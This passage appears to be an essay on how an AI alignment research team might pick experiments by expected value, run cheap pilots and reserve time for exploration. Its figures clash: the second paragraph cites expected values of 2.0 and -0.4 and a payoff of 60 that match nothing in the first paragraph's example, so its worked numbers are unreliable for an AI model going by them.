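Some experiments are worth running because they could reveal an unlikely but serious problem. Suppose the honesty team thinks there is a 5% chance that its new training data will cause a serious flaw. Releasing a model with the flaw would do 100 units of harm, and a test that would reliably catch it would use resources worth 1 unit. The test's expected net benefit is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4 units, even though it has a 95% chance of finding nothing. A team that ran only experiments with a roughly 50% chance of finding a problem would skip this test.

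Expected value is harder to use when the chance of success is small. If the new approach has a 1% chance instead of 5%, its expected value falls from 2.0 to −0.4. A forecasting record would need about 120 such experiments to distinguish a 5% success rate from 1% reliably, and few teams will ever run that many. The payoff of 60 is also a guess, and the researcher who proposes the idea has an incentive to guess high. Someone without a stake should estimate the payoff too, and the team should look for a small first step that would reveal failure early. If a pilot that takes a tenth of the full experiment's resources could decisively test the new approach, it would be worth running even at a 1% chance of success, with an expected value of 0.01 × 59 − 0.1 = 0.49.

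Forecasts also can't help with results that nobody has thought of. The emergent misalignment team found its effect while working on something else, so no list of proposals would have included it. Even among listed ideas, ranking by forecast captures only part of the possible gain, a share roughly equal to the correlation between forecasts and results.

For these reasons, a team should keep some time for work that doesn't need a forecast to justify it. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs divide their resources, gives some support to this. In its simulations, the labs would have produced substantially less work, with substantially fewer citations, if they had never explored. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and the simulations depend on a model of how labs choose, so an alignment team can't use the study to decide how much to explore.

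A team with time for ten experiments might choose seven by expected value, draw one at random from the ideas it rejected, and keep the remaining time for exploration. These proportions are a starting point. If the randomly drawn ideas do as well as the chosen ones over several years, the forecasts are adding little to the team's choices, and it can give more time to random draws and exploration.
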